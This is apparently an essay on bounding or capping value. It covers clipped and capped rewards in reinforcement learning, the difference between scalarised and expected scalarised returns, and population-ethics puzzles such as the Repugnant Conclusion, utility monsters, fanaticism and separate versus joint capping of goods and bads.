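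Chen and colleagues give an example with four requirements, some of which depend on others. When all four hold, progress is 1. With the decay setting at 1, breaking the first requirement lowers progress to 0.376, correcting the error raises it to 0.75, and meeting the requirement again brings it back to 1. These changes are −0.624, 0.374 and 0.25, which add up to 0. Clipping turns them into −0.3, 0.3 and 0.25, so the agent gains 0.25 for ending where it began. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that clipping need not preserve the sum, and they don't claim that the clipped reward favours the same behaviour as the original. Their agents still achieved success rates up to 10 points above those of a rival method on household tasks.

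### What a Markovian reward can't express

A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the present state and action. A capped return generally isn't Markovian. Suppose an agent earns 1 point each time it presses a button, up to a cap of 10. The tenth press should earn 1 point and the eleventh nothing, although the button and the action are the same, so no fixed reward for pressing the button can match the capped return.

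Skalse and Abate prove a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If two Markovian rewards rank all possible histories of states and actions in the same order, the return under one equals the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Applying a saturating function such as 1 − e^(−x) to a Markovian reward's return keeps the order but changes the values nonlinearly, so no Markovian reward can produce the transformed return. The theorem doesn't directly cover a hard cap, which changes the order by making every return above the cap equal.

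The proof assumes that γ is at least 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider a mild restriction because designers typically choose 0.9 or more. It also covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in the environment. If only the possible sequences count, there are exceptions. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines how much reward the agent has received. But a designer would have to know the whole tree to write a reward that uses this, and the reward wouldn't carry over to another environment.

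Skalse and Abate also examine a rule, similar to a cap, that ranks policies by their average return on a first objective until that return reaches a threshold, and by a second objective after that. No Markovian reward reproduces this ranking unless the threshold makes no difference or the two objectives rank all policies alike. This result applies to the complete ranking. If a designer only wants one particular fixed policy to rank highest, some Markovian reward will achieve that. Skalse and Abate require the complete ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

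The usual solution is to include the running total of rewards in the state. Many learning methods split a return into the reward now and the expected value of everything after it. Under a cap, that expected value depends on how much the agent has already earned, so, as Vamplew and colleagues explain, the agent needs a record of past rewards as well as a view of its surroundings. This gives the agent more to learn, because it may have to act differently in the same place depending on its earnings.

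Even a plain weighted sum can require memory if its terms have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing once and then working is worth 3.20, and playing twice and then working is worth 3.18. The agent therefore plays now and plans to work from the next step on. If it repeats this calculation at every step, it plays forever, which is worth only 1.00.

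Pitis proves that no Markovian combination can avoid such conflicts for all possible objectives, given four assumptions:

- Each objective and their combination follow the standard axioms of expected utility.
- Today's plans for tomorrow agree with tomorrow's preferences.
- If every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combination.
- The rule works for any set of objectives, and each objective can affect the outcome.

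The impossibility disappears when all objectives have the same discount factor. If the factors differ, adding one number per objective to the state and multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step is enough to remove it. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more before working is then worth 2.68 and working immediately is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan and works.

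This solution creates a new kind of swamping. After ten steps, the weight on play has fallen to about 0.3% of the weight on work. The decline comes from the discount factors, so capping what either activity earns per step wouldn't stop it. Pitis proposes moving the weights partway back towards their starting values at each step, which gives up some consistency over time.

### Before or after averaging

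Suppose an agent's return is 0 or 20 with equal chance, and the cap is 10. The average return is 10, so capping the average changes nothing. If the designer caps each return before averaging, the returns become 0 or 10, and the average falls to 5.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning has a name for each order of averaging and applying the utility function u. The *scalarised expected return* (SER) averages the return on each objective and then applies u, giving u(E[R]). The *expected scalarised return* (ESR) applies u to each episode's returns and then averages the results, giving E[u(R)]. The two are equal when u is a plain weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues recommend ESR when the outcome of each episode matters and SER when only the average over many episodes matters.

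ESR guards against rare disasters better than SER does. Consider an agent that earns 20 in 99 episodes out of 100 and loses 500 in the other. Its average return is 14.8, so under SER with a cap of 10 it scores 10, the same as an agent that safely earns 10 every time. Under ESR the good episodes count for only 10 each, and the risky agent scores 4.9. This protection depends on leaving losses uncapped. If the designer also sets a floor of 0 on each episode, the risky agent scores 9.9, only 0.1 less than the safe one. Whether the cap is applied before or after averaging matters less if safety has its own uncapped term outside the task's cap, since a 1% chance of losing 500 then subtracts 5 points under either criterion.

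Mead and colleagues use a capped ESR to train cautious agents. They want to maximise *conditional value at risk*, the average return of the worst episodes, for instance the worst 20%. Earlier methods threw away the other 80% of episodes during training. Mead and colleagues keep all of them but cap their returns. They prove that this gives the same best behaviour if the cap is the return that separates the worst 20% of the best agent's episodes from the rest. The best agent already reaches that cap in all its other episodes, so only the worst ones could have a higher capped return.

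One test is a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and places six bets, with an 80% chance of winning each. Betting everything each time has the highest average gain, about 252 tokens, but the agent has only about a 26% chance of winning all six bets, and otherwise it loses everything. With a cap of 16, SER, which caps the average gain, gives this strategy 16, the maximum. ESR, which caps the gain from each outcome before averaging, gives it about −7.6, which is worse than not betting.

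In another test, the agent had to cross a maze by either a short route past a guard who might impose a heavy penalty or a longer, safe route. All six agents trained with capped returns learned the safe route. Of six trained with a stronger version of the older method, two learned it, one took the short route and three never reached the goal. The capping method estimates the right cap from recent episodes, and a minimum keeps the cap from starting too low. The results depended heavily on this minimum. When it was high, agents settled on the short route and never discovered the safe one.

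The two criteria can lead to very different behaviour even when the utility function rewards balance. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated taxi to serve two groups of passengers, with diminishing returns for each. Under ESR the taxi served both groups in every episode, while under SER it served only one group per episode and varied which, so service was balanced only on average. If the two objectives were task success and safety, the same pattern would mean that some episodes neglect safety and others make up for it.

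A smaller example with the same scores as one of theirs shows why. An agent first earns 1 point on each of two objectives, then chooses between 8 more on the first, 8 more on the second, or 3 more on both. Its utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two totals. Under ESR it chooses 3 on both, which gives a utility of log 16, while either of the other options gives log 9. Under SER it does better by picking one of those other two at random, because the average total is then 5 on each objective, which gives a utility of log 25. If the first step had earned 2 points on the first objective and none on the second, the best choice under ESR would be to add 8 to the second, so the best choice depends on what the agent has already earned.

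Kim and colleagues' algorithm learns only from recorded behaviour and can apply one function to each episode and another to the average across episodes. In one experiment, a simulated walking robot was trained to maximise distance relative to energy use. It often collapsed when the objective put too much emphasis on saving energy. The researchers prevented this by adding a safety term, the logarithm of the safety return minus 80% of its maximum. This term falls without limit as the safety return drops towards the 80% threshold, so distance can't easily compensate. But the objective, as written, takes the logarithm of the average, so it keeps the average above the threshold while still allowing single episodes to fall below it.

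*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) studies objectives that apply a function with diminishing returns after averaging. Fixed rewards can't generally express these objectives, so the method calculates temporary rewards from the slope of the function at the agent's current average behaviour, improves the behaviour a little, and recalculates. The best versions reach an error of ε, plus an additional error that depends on the kind of behaviour the agent can represent. The number of episodes they need grows as 1/ε², the same rate as for ordinary rewards. The guarantees require a smooth function that adds up over the steps of an episode, so they don't cover a hard cap on the average return of the whole episode.

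## Do ceilings on value solve swamping in theories of welfare?

Philosophers who compare lives and populations also have to decide where a cap should go. In *population ethics*, the study of how to rank populations of different sizes, each life gets a number for its *welfare*, meaning how good it is for the person living it. A life at zero is no better or worse than having no experiences at all. On the *total view*, the simplest theory, the best population is the one with the highest total welfare. A large enough number of people, a long enough life or a high enough welfare for one person can then outweigh everything else.

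### Large populations, long lives and utility monsters

Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* describes what he called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*. It says that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. On the total view, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 are worse than any population of more than a trillion people with a welfare of 1. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, compares this to milk, since enough bottles with one drop in each hold more milk than a few full ones.

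J. M. E. McTaggart raised the problem of length in the 1920s, when he compared a million years of rich human life with the life of a creature like an oyster, which has very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* quotes Roger Crisp's retelling from his 1997 book on John Stuart Mill. An angel offers a soul either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77, or an oyster's life of mild pleasure that can last as long as the soul likes. If a year as Haydn is worth a thousand years as the oyster, the oyster's life is worth more once it lasts longer than 77,000 years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, many people say they would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length, though some accept that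 a long enough oyster life would be better.

The third problem comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined *utility monsters*, beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Stroppa's *The Monstrous Conclusion* presents a version without the sacrifice. On the total view, a world containing only one sufficiently happy person would be better than a world of a hundred billion people with excellent lives. Because that one person lives alone, neither harm to others nor inequality can explain why the conclusion seems wrong. Using average welfare instead of the total doesn't help, because the one-person world has the higher average too.

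### Capping the value of numbers

In 1984 Parfit examined the *Limited Quantity View*, which limits how much value additional people can add. His 2016 paper describes a family of such theories, in which every extra life worth living makes the world better, but each adds less than the one before, and the total has an upper limit. He illustrates this with the series ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds 1. If lives barely worth living can never add up to more than 1, a population worth 2 is better than any number of such lives.

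The effect of a cap depends on which lives share it. In Parfit's statement, the value of a life falls with the number of other people at the same level of welfare. Read literally, this gives each level its own cap. A population spread over a thousand slightly different levels, all barely worth living, could then be worth nearly a thousand times as much as one level's cap allows. To prevent this, the theory has to count neighbouring levels together.

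Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng developed theories in the 1980s that do this by working with the whole population. In these *variable-value* theories, an extra life is worth less when more people already exist. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, write Ng's version as

value = f(n) × average welfare,

where n is the number of people and f never falls as n rises. If f(n) is proportional to n, this is the total view, and if f(n) is constant, only the average matters. The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion exactly when f has an upper limit.

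Let f(n) be the saturating function 10n/(n + 10), with n in billions and a cap of 10.

| Population | Welfare of each person | f(n) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 9.90 | 9.9 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 9.90 | 396 |
| 1 trillion | 60 | 9.90 | 594 |
| 50 million | 100 | 0.050 | 4.98 |
| 10 billion | 1 | 5 | 5 |

No number of people at level 1 can be worth 10, so they can never outrank ten billion excellent lives. Population size still matters, since a trillion people at level 60 rank above ten billion at level 100. But the last two rows show that fifty million excellent lives rank below ten billion lives barely worth living. The formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that every excellent population is worse than some larger population of lives barely worth living, but it still gives that ranking for some small excellent populations.

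Spears and Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* that this defect is hard to remove. They assume the very modest principle that adding someone who is very well off by today's standards, such as a professor in a rich country, doesn't make the world worse if it harms nobody. They also assume that humanity has a long future in which people are better off on average than they have been so far. Given both assumptions, variable-value theories that sometimes reject adding lives worth living imply countless instances of the Repugnant Conclusion.

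In the formula above, f has almost stopped rising at a population of a trillion. If those people have an average welfare of 100, adding a person at level 98 makes the world slightly worse, because the lower average outweighs the gain from the larger number. Replacing both 10s in the formula with 1,000 makes any addition above level 50 an improvement. But ten billion people at level 100 are now worth 990, while the ceiling for people at level 1 has risen to 1,000, so more than 100 trillion of them would be better than the ten billion. Raising the ceiling therefore keeps additional good lives valuable in a large population, but it also lets enough people at a low level outweigh a smaller population at a high level.

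Variable-value theories also imply what Gustaf Arrhenius named the *Sadistic Conclusion*, that adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. Under the original formula, a population of ten billion people at level 100 has a value of 500. Adding ten billion people at level 1 cuts the average to 50.5 and the value to 337, while adding 100 million people at level −10 cuts the value only to 497. Choosing a different f wouldn't help. Bossert and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of theories that includes Hurka's and Ng's, every theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic one. The proof assumes that inequality within a fixed group matters less and less as an equally well-off group around it grows.

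Theodore Sider described a theory that escapes by violating that assumption. It ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off and multiplies their welfare by 1, β, β² and so on, where β is a fraction. It treats negative welfare the same way, starting from the worst off. If β is ½, any number of people at level 1 are worth less than 2, and adding a life worth living never makes things worse. But the best-off person always gets the largest weight. Two people at level 10 are worth 10 + 5 = 15, while one at 15 and one at 2 are worth 15 + 1 = 16, so the theory ranks the second pair higher even though they have less welfare in total and share it less equally. Sider rejected the theory because of results like this.

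Ng's formula also doesn't protect against the monster, because it caps the effect of population size but not average welfare. With the original f, a single person whose welfare is just over 500 billion is worth more than the ten billion people at level 100.

### Capping the value of one life

In the oyster's case, the natural place for a cap is on the value that years of life can add. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, considers both a hard cap and a saturating function. With a hard cap, the oyster's pleasure stops being good for it after some days, months or years, although the oyster still feels it. With a saturating function, each further year still adds a little value. Either would make Haydn's life better than the oyster's, provided the oyster's limit is below the value of his life.

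A defender of this answer has to explain why the value of human goods doesn't decline in the same way. Suppose each year of any life were worth half as much as the year before. By his tenth birthday, Haydn would have had 99.9% of all the value his life could contain, before he had composed any of his great works. Kraut recognises that the decline would have to be slower for human goods, or start later. He also considers an answer that needs no cap, which is that an oyster's good moments may not add up to a better life because it has no idea of itself as something that lasts.

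To deal with the monster, Stroppa proposes capping how much one person's welfare can contribute to the value of a population. The proposal is a form of *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians commonly add up g(w) for every person, where w is the person's welfare and g is a function with diminishing returns. In *Asymptotic Prioritarianism*, g also has an upper limit, so once the monster is very happy, making it even happier adds little value.

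Suppose a person at welfare level w counts for g(w) = 100w/(w + 100). A person at level 100 then counts for 50, and nobody can count for as much as 100, so two people at level 100 together count for more than any one utility monster.

This protection has a drawback that Stroppa calls the Absolute Priority Condition. Under the same function, someone who goes from 0 to 1 adds 0.99 to the value of the population. Someone at 10,000 counts for just over 99, and no further gain to them, however large, can add as much as that one unit did. Ordinary prioritarians already accept something close to this. If returns diminish to zero, then for a gain of any size there is someone so well off that the gain matters less than a one-unit gain for a person at 0. The cap goes further, because no gain to someone at 10,000 is large enough to matter as much as that unit.

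Stroppa argues that anyone who wants to avoid the monster has to accept a condition of this kind somewhere. The argument starts with a population that is worse than some monster. Its members' lives improve by small steps until no monster, however happy, is better, and at every step the monster also gains enormously. By the end the monster is no longer better than the population, so at some step a small improvement to an ordinary life must have counted for at least as much as the monster's enormous gain.

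Capping the value of each life makes the Repugnant Conclusion slightly worse, though. On the total view, it takes 100 people at level 1 to equal one person at level 100. Under the capped g it takes about 51, because the cap reduces the excellent life's value far more than the poor one's. Stroppa therefore recommends combining the cap with another theory. This could be a variable-value theory, which would also limit how much population size contributes, or a *critical-level* theory, in which a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. Both combinations avoid the two conclusions, but they have the problems of the theories they combine.

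### Tiny chances of vast goods

The strongest case for a ceiling comes from choices under risk. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks like a good deal because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

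Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it ranks every sure thing, however good, below an arbitrarily small chance of some sufficiently large payoff. A *timid* theory sometimes ranks a chance of one payoff above a slightly lower chance of another, however much larger the second payoff is. They prove that every theory is reckless, timid or *non-transitive*, meaning that it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

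If a theory ranks gambles by expected value, it is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. Without a limit, for any sure thing and any probability p, some payoff is more than 1/p times as good as the sure thing, so a chance p of that payoff has the higher expected value. With a ceiling, no payoff is good enough once p is small enough. If x years of happy life are worth x/(x + 100), the dying person accepts five trades, which give a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, and refuses the sixth.

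A cap on the value of each person's life isn't enough to prevent swamping. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, describes a donor with $2,000 who can give to one of two charities. One would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. The research is still the better choice under the total view combined with expected value, and would also be better for a large enough finite number of lives. Wilkinson deliberately spreads the value over many people so that a limit on what one life can contribute makes no difference. Stroppa's g therefore wouldn't solve the donor's problem, and only a ceiling on the combined value of all lives would.

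If value is unbounded, the St. Petersburg game, which has infinite expected value, is also better than every prize it can pay. Suppose you hold a ticket for one such game and a second, independent game is about to begin. Whatever the first ticket pays, you would rather trade the winnings for a ticket to the second game, even though the two games are equally good. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories face a version of this problem even if they don't use expected value. Under weak further assumptions, these theories also rank any chance of an infinite good above every finite good.

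Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls *fanaticism*. He grants that it is counterintuitive but thinks our intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. Jurors in one experiment were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. But his main argument is that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it.

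### What a ceiling costs

Some of the problems with a ceiling arise close to it. Suppose that 10 billion years of happy life would bring a person extremely near the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. One gives 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra happy years can add almost nothing to a life that is already near the ceiling, but the extra second of misery still counts because the life on tails is nowhere near it. So the theory can favour the first gamble. Because the odds are even, nobody can defend that choice as a refusal to chase tiny probabilities.

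The second cost arises when the ceiling applies to everyone together. Parfit's version of the objection concerns ancient Egypt, and its steps are these:

- The theory caps the combined value of all lives, whenever and wherever people live them.
- How much a new life adds therefore depends on how many good lives there have been elsewhere.
- We can't affect the lives of the ancient Egyptians, and how they went has no bearing on whether it would be good to have a child now.
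- So the theory is false.

With Parfit's series, a child adds ½ if nobody else ever lives at that level and 1/2,048 if ten others do, so research in Egyptology could help a couple decide whether to have children. In *What's really wrong with the Limited Quantity View* (2001), Tim Mulgan argues that Parfit's argument against that view fails, but that a more general objection defeats the view and a broad range of other utilitarian theories. Stroppa counts Mulgan among the philosophers who think dependence on unaffected people is reason enough to reject a theory.

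A defender of the ceiling could deny the third step and say that a little dependence is harmless. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case in which the dependence is extreme. Suppose a distant galaxy might contain a large number of good lives, and we can't influence whether it does. One project has a tiny probability of creating the same number of good lives here, but only if that galaxy is empty. Another has a probability a trillion times greater of creating a trillion times as many, but only if the galaxy is full. The second project seems obviously better. Yet if the distant lives alone bring the world close enough to the ceiling, a theory with a ceiling doesn't rank the second project higher.

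Stroppa's cap avoids this objection because g depends only on one person's welfare. For the same reason, it doesn't help with the positronium charity. Within expected value theory, a cap on the combined value of all lives is what stops tiny chances of vast populations from outweighing everything else, and that same cap makes choices here depend on distant lives.

A theory with a ceiling on value can still favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If there was a conspiracy, even a benefit to a few people adds a lot. The theory may therefore favour helping a few people in the unlikely case over helping everyone in the likely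 one.

### Ranking goods instead of capping them

Parfit rejected ceilings for another reason. He thought it indefensible to say that suffering matters less the more people suffer, and equally implausible to cap the value of good lives but not the badness of suffering. Capping only the value of good lives leads to what he called the Absurd Conclusion, in which a good population becomes bad just by growing, even though the proportion of good lives to bad stays the same.

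The main alternative to a ceiling is to rank some goods above others. Mill held that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. Kraut gives the same answer in the oyster case and compares it to grading, where a student who writes C papers doesn't become better than one who writes fewer A papers by writing more C papers. This ranking is weaker than strict priority, because it requires only that *enough* of the higher good be better than any amount of the lower. A small loss of the higher good might still be worth a large gain in the lower one.

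A ceiling can give the same verdict with ordinary numbers. If an oyster's pleasures can never total more than 10 and Haydn's life is worth 50, his life is better than an oyster's of any length. Under the ceiling, later years of oyster life add almost nothing. In Parfit's 2016 theory, the *Imprecise Lexical View*, by contrast, every additional simple life adds as much as the one before, and their combined value has no upper limit, yet enough excellent lives are still better than any number of them. Real numbers can't represent this, because if each simple life added the same positive amount, enough of them would exceed any number assigned to the excellent lives. Parfit accepts this and concludes that numbers can't represent value of this kind.

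Ranking goods doesn't by itself settle how to choose under risk. If a theory treats the higher good as infinitely more valuable than the lower and multiplies value by probability, any chance of the higher good, however small, outweighs any certain amount of the lower. This leads to the same recklessness that a ceiling was supposed to prevent.

The best-known objection to ranking goods uses small steps. Parfit imagined a series of worlds that lose the best things in life one at a time, starting with Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, until only muzak and potatoes remain. Arrhenius applied similar reasoning to days of life, ordered so that each is only marginally worse than the one before, perhaps by a single pinprick. If some number of the best days is better than any number of the worst, then somewhere in the series some number of one kind of day must be better than any number of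 the next kind, which is hard to believe if the two differ by only a pinprick.

The same objection applies to ceilings. In the example with Ng's formula, a trillion people at level 100 are worth 990.1, while a population at level 99 is always worth less than 990, however large it is. No increase in numbers can therefore make up for lowering the trillion people's level by one point.

Parfit tries to avoid such sharp breaks by denying that values are precise. A doctor's life might be neither better nor worse than a fairly successful writer's, and also neither better nor worse than a slightly more successful writer's, even though the second writer's life is better than the first's. Similarly, a long series of worlds can run from excellent lives to barely good ones without any world being better or worse than its neighbour, and the first can still be better than the last. Parfit applies this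 to people who stop developing at slightly earlier and earlier ages. The best adult lives need not be better than any number of the best lives of people who stopped developing at 12, and the same holds for each further step to an earlier age. But the best adult lives can still be better than any number of lives with only the pleasures of a baby.

The reply is harder to defend against an argument that adds people and then evens out their welfare. The argument starts with a population at level 100. Raising everyone to 101 and adding a million times as many people at level 95 is surely an improvement. Bringing everyone to 99 then looks like another improvement, since almost everybody gains four points and a tiny minority loses two. If both steps are improvements, a much larger population at 99 is better than the original one at 100, and repeating the steps eventually favors a vast population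 with lives barely worth living. Parfit has to say that the second step isn't an improvement and that the worlds before and after it are only imprecisely equal. He admits that this isn't plausible in itself, but argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is even harder to believe.

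## What happens when goods and bads are capped separately?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) refuses to cap the badness of suffering, partly because of a comparison between two hells. In the first, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In the second, ten million people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. If only the quality of each life matters, the first hell is worse, because everyone in it suffers for a day longer. But the second contains nearly a million times as much suffering, so the amount must matter too. If the badness of suffering had an upper limit, past some point it would hardly matter whether one more person suffered extreme agony. Parfit found this much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion.

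A theory that agrees with Parfit about suffering but still caps the value of good lives has a cap on one side only. It limits how much good lives can add in any period, such as a century, but not how much bad lives can subtract.

### The Absurd Conclusion

A theory that caps the value of good in people's lives but not the badness of suffering can rank a population of very well-off people below a smaller, worse-off one. Suppose everyone in an enormous population has a far better life than people have today, but each life includes some intense suffering. Once the good in these lives has reached its cap, another life adds no positive value, but its suffering still counts. If the population is large enough, the theory ranks it below ten billion people living about as well as people do now. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. He avoided it by saying that an extra life makes the world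 worse only if it isn't worth living, so the suffering in an extra life doesn't count when the rest of that life makes up for it.

The *Absurd Conclusion* still follows after this change. Parfit imagines an enormous number of future people, nearly all with much better lives than most people have now. One in every ten billion has a disease that makes him suffer and makes his life not worth living. In one future, all these people live in the same century, on Earth-like planets that have joined the Solar System. In the other, each group of ten billion lives in a different century. Both futures contain the same number of lives of the same quality, yet the theory implies that the first is very bad and the second very good.

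Suppose ten billion excellent lives are enough to reach a cap of 100 points per century, and each bad life subtracts 1 point.

| Groups of ten billion | All in one century | One group per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 50 | 50 | 4,950 |
| 100 | 0 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | −900 | 99,000 |

Without the cap, the thousand groups would be worth 99,000 whenever they lived, and the bad lives would subtract only 1% of the good. With the cap, those few bad lives make the crowded century worse than an empty one. The bad term now outweighs the good term because only the good term has stopped growing.

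In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek consider whether the absurdity lies only in treating time differently from space. If so, a single cap for the whole of history would remove it. In the example, the thousand groups would then be worth −900 whether they lived together or in separate centuries. But this leads to what they call Another Absurd Conclusion, in which adding more groups exactly like a very good population makes the whole worse, and eventually very bad. Even if it is good that there is life on Earth, it could be bad that there is also life on many other planets, none of them any worse than Earth.

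Capping the bad lives as well only partly solves this. Sider's theory discounts good and bad lives separately, giving each life half the weight of the one before. Suppose excellent lives are at level 100 and bad ones at −100, and a group contains ten billion excellent lives and one bad life. The excellent lives are worth almost exactly 200 and the bad life subtracts 100, which leaves 100. Adding a second identical group lowers the total to 50, and a third lowers it to 25. The total never falls below zero, but each added group still makes things worse. The theory also counts the second sufferer for half as much as the first, which Parfit thought indefensible.

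Parfit himself responded by removing the cap on good lives. In his later work this became what he called the Simple View, which holds that any life worth living is good in itself and that more such lives add value without limit. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that this avoids both absurd conclusions but makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to escape.

In 1984 Parfit considered avoiding this problem with a *Valueless Level*. A life below this level may be worth living for the person who has it, but it doesn't make the world better. Lives above the level add value without limit. The combined value of the lower lives therefore has a cap of zero, and a version of the problem returns. A large enough future with ten billion people just below the level for every one who suffers is worse than a future with no people at all. Enough lives just above the level can also still outweigh ten billion excellent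 ones. Raising the level makes this second result easier to accept but the first harder. Parfit found that ranking the best lives above any number of mediocre ones led to similar results, and he concluded that he hadn't wholly solved the problem.

### Two caps or one

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) came to the same question in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought about how hard it is to reach a future close to the best one possible. They set the value of extinction at 0 and of the best feasible future at 1, and call a future *mostly great* if its value is above 0.5. If value grows in proportion to resources, few futures are mostly great. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies.

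A low cap may make the target easier to hit, since a civilisation could get close to the cap with a tiny share of those resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that whether it does depends on how the theory combines goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. Under *separate capping*, the theory applies one bounded function to the goods and another to the bads, then combines the results. Under *joint capping*, it subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies a bounded function to the difference. A designer faces the same choice between clipping each reward term and clipping their total.

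Their example compares 10 units of good and 1 of bad with 5 units of good and none of bad, using the capping function f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/2). Separate capping applies f to goods and bads separately and then subtracts, so the first option scores f(10) − f(1) = 0.99 − 0.39 = 0.60. Joint capping subtracts first, so the same option scores f(9) = 0.99. The second option scores f(5) = 0.92 either way, so it ranks higher under separate capping and lower under joint capping. With a function that flattens more slowly, 1 − e^(−x/5), the first option ranks higher under both methods.

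| | Separate, e^(−x/2) | Joint, e^(−x/2) | Separate, e^(−x/5) | Joint, e^(−x/5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 5 goods, no bads | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Under joint capping, the first option always scores higher, because its balance is 9 and the second option's is 5. Under separate capping, it scores higher only if its last five goods add more than its one bad subtracts. With the faster curve, those goods add 0.08 and the bad subtracts 0.39, so the second option scores higher. With the slower curve, they add 0.23 and the bad subtracts 0.18, so the first option does. The ranking switches when the constant in the exponent, which is 2 for the faster curve and 5 for the slower one, is about 4.2.

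Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the two methods will disagree here unless the function is implausibly insensitive to bads. The slower curve doesn't seem that insensitive, since it treats the first bad exactly as seriously as the first good. The methods agree on that curve because five goods are still well below the cap. They disagree when the goods have nearly reached their cap while the bads are still on the steepest part of their curve. With the faster curve, a tiny amount of bad outweighs 148 times as much additional good when there are 10 goods, and about 22,000 times as much when there are 20.

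### A star system's worth of bads

This imbalance becomes enormous at the scale of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a *common-sense utopia* in which a hundred billion people at any time live on or near Earth, happy, free and at peace. Many people would call that a mostly great future, so suppose it gets at least halfway to the cap on goods. If the theory treats goods and bads symmetrically, one star system's worth of bads also gets at least halfway to the cap on bads.

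Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² stars that humanity could ever affect, and one part in 10²² of it is bad. The bads add up to one star system's worth and subtract at least 0.5. The goods can't add more than 1, so the future isn't mostly great. The same fraction of the world's $400 trillion of wealth would be four-millionths of a cent, to adapt a comparison in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*.

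The function 1 − 2^(−x), with x in star systems, gives the common-sense utopia a value of exactly 0.5. The civilisation's value is 0.93 if one part in 10²³ of it is bad, 0.5 if one part in 10²² is, and 0.001 if one part in 10²¹ is. If the worst possible amount of bads counts 100 times as much as the best possible amount of goods, less than a hundredth of a star system's worth of bads brings the value below 0.5.

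A star system's worth of suffering is a great deal, even though the fraction makes it look negligible. It could mean a hundred billion people at any time whose lives are as bad as those in the utopia are good. Someone who agrees with Parfit that other people's happiness doesn't make suffering less bad might accept that this much misery spoils any future. The result is harder to accept for someone who thinks vast numbers of good lives can compensate for the misery.

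Raising the cap on goods would let them compensate for more bads. But, as Forethought notes, a high enough cap makes value nearly proportional to resources again. The common-sense utopia then achieves almost none of the possible value, even though the low cap was meant to make it count as mostly great.

### Scale tipping

Under joint capping, a civilisation can contain many bads and still come close to the cap. If the function is 1 − e^(−x/2), where x is goods minus bads, and there are 100 units of good, raising the bads from 1 unit to 50 changes the value by less than one ten-billionth. Goods beyond the cap offset the additional bads, just as a high task score offsets a penalty when a designer clips the total. Joint capping does avoid the problem of identical groups, because adding copies of a group whose goods outweigh its bads increases the balance and moves the total closer to the cap.

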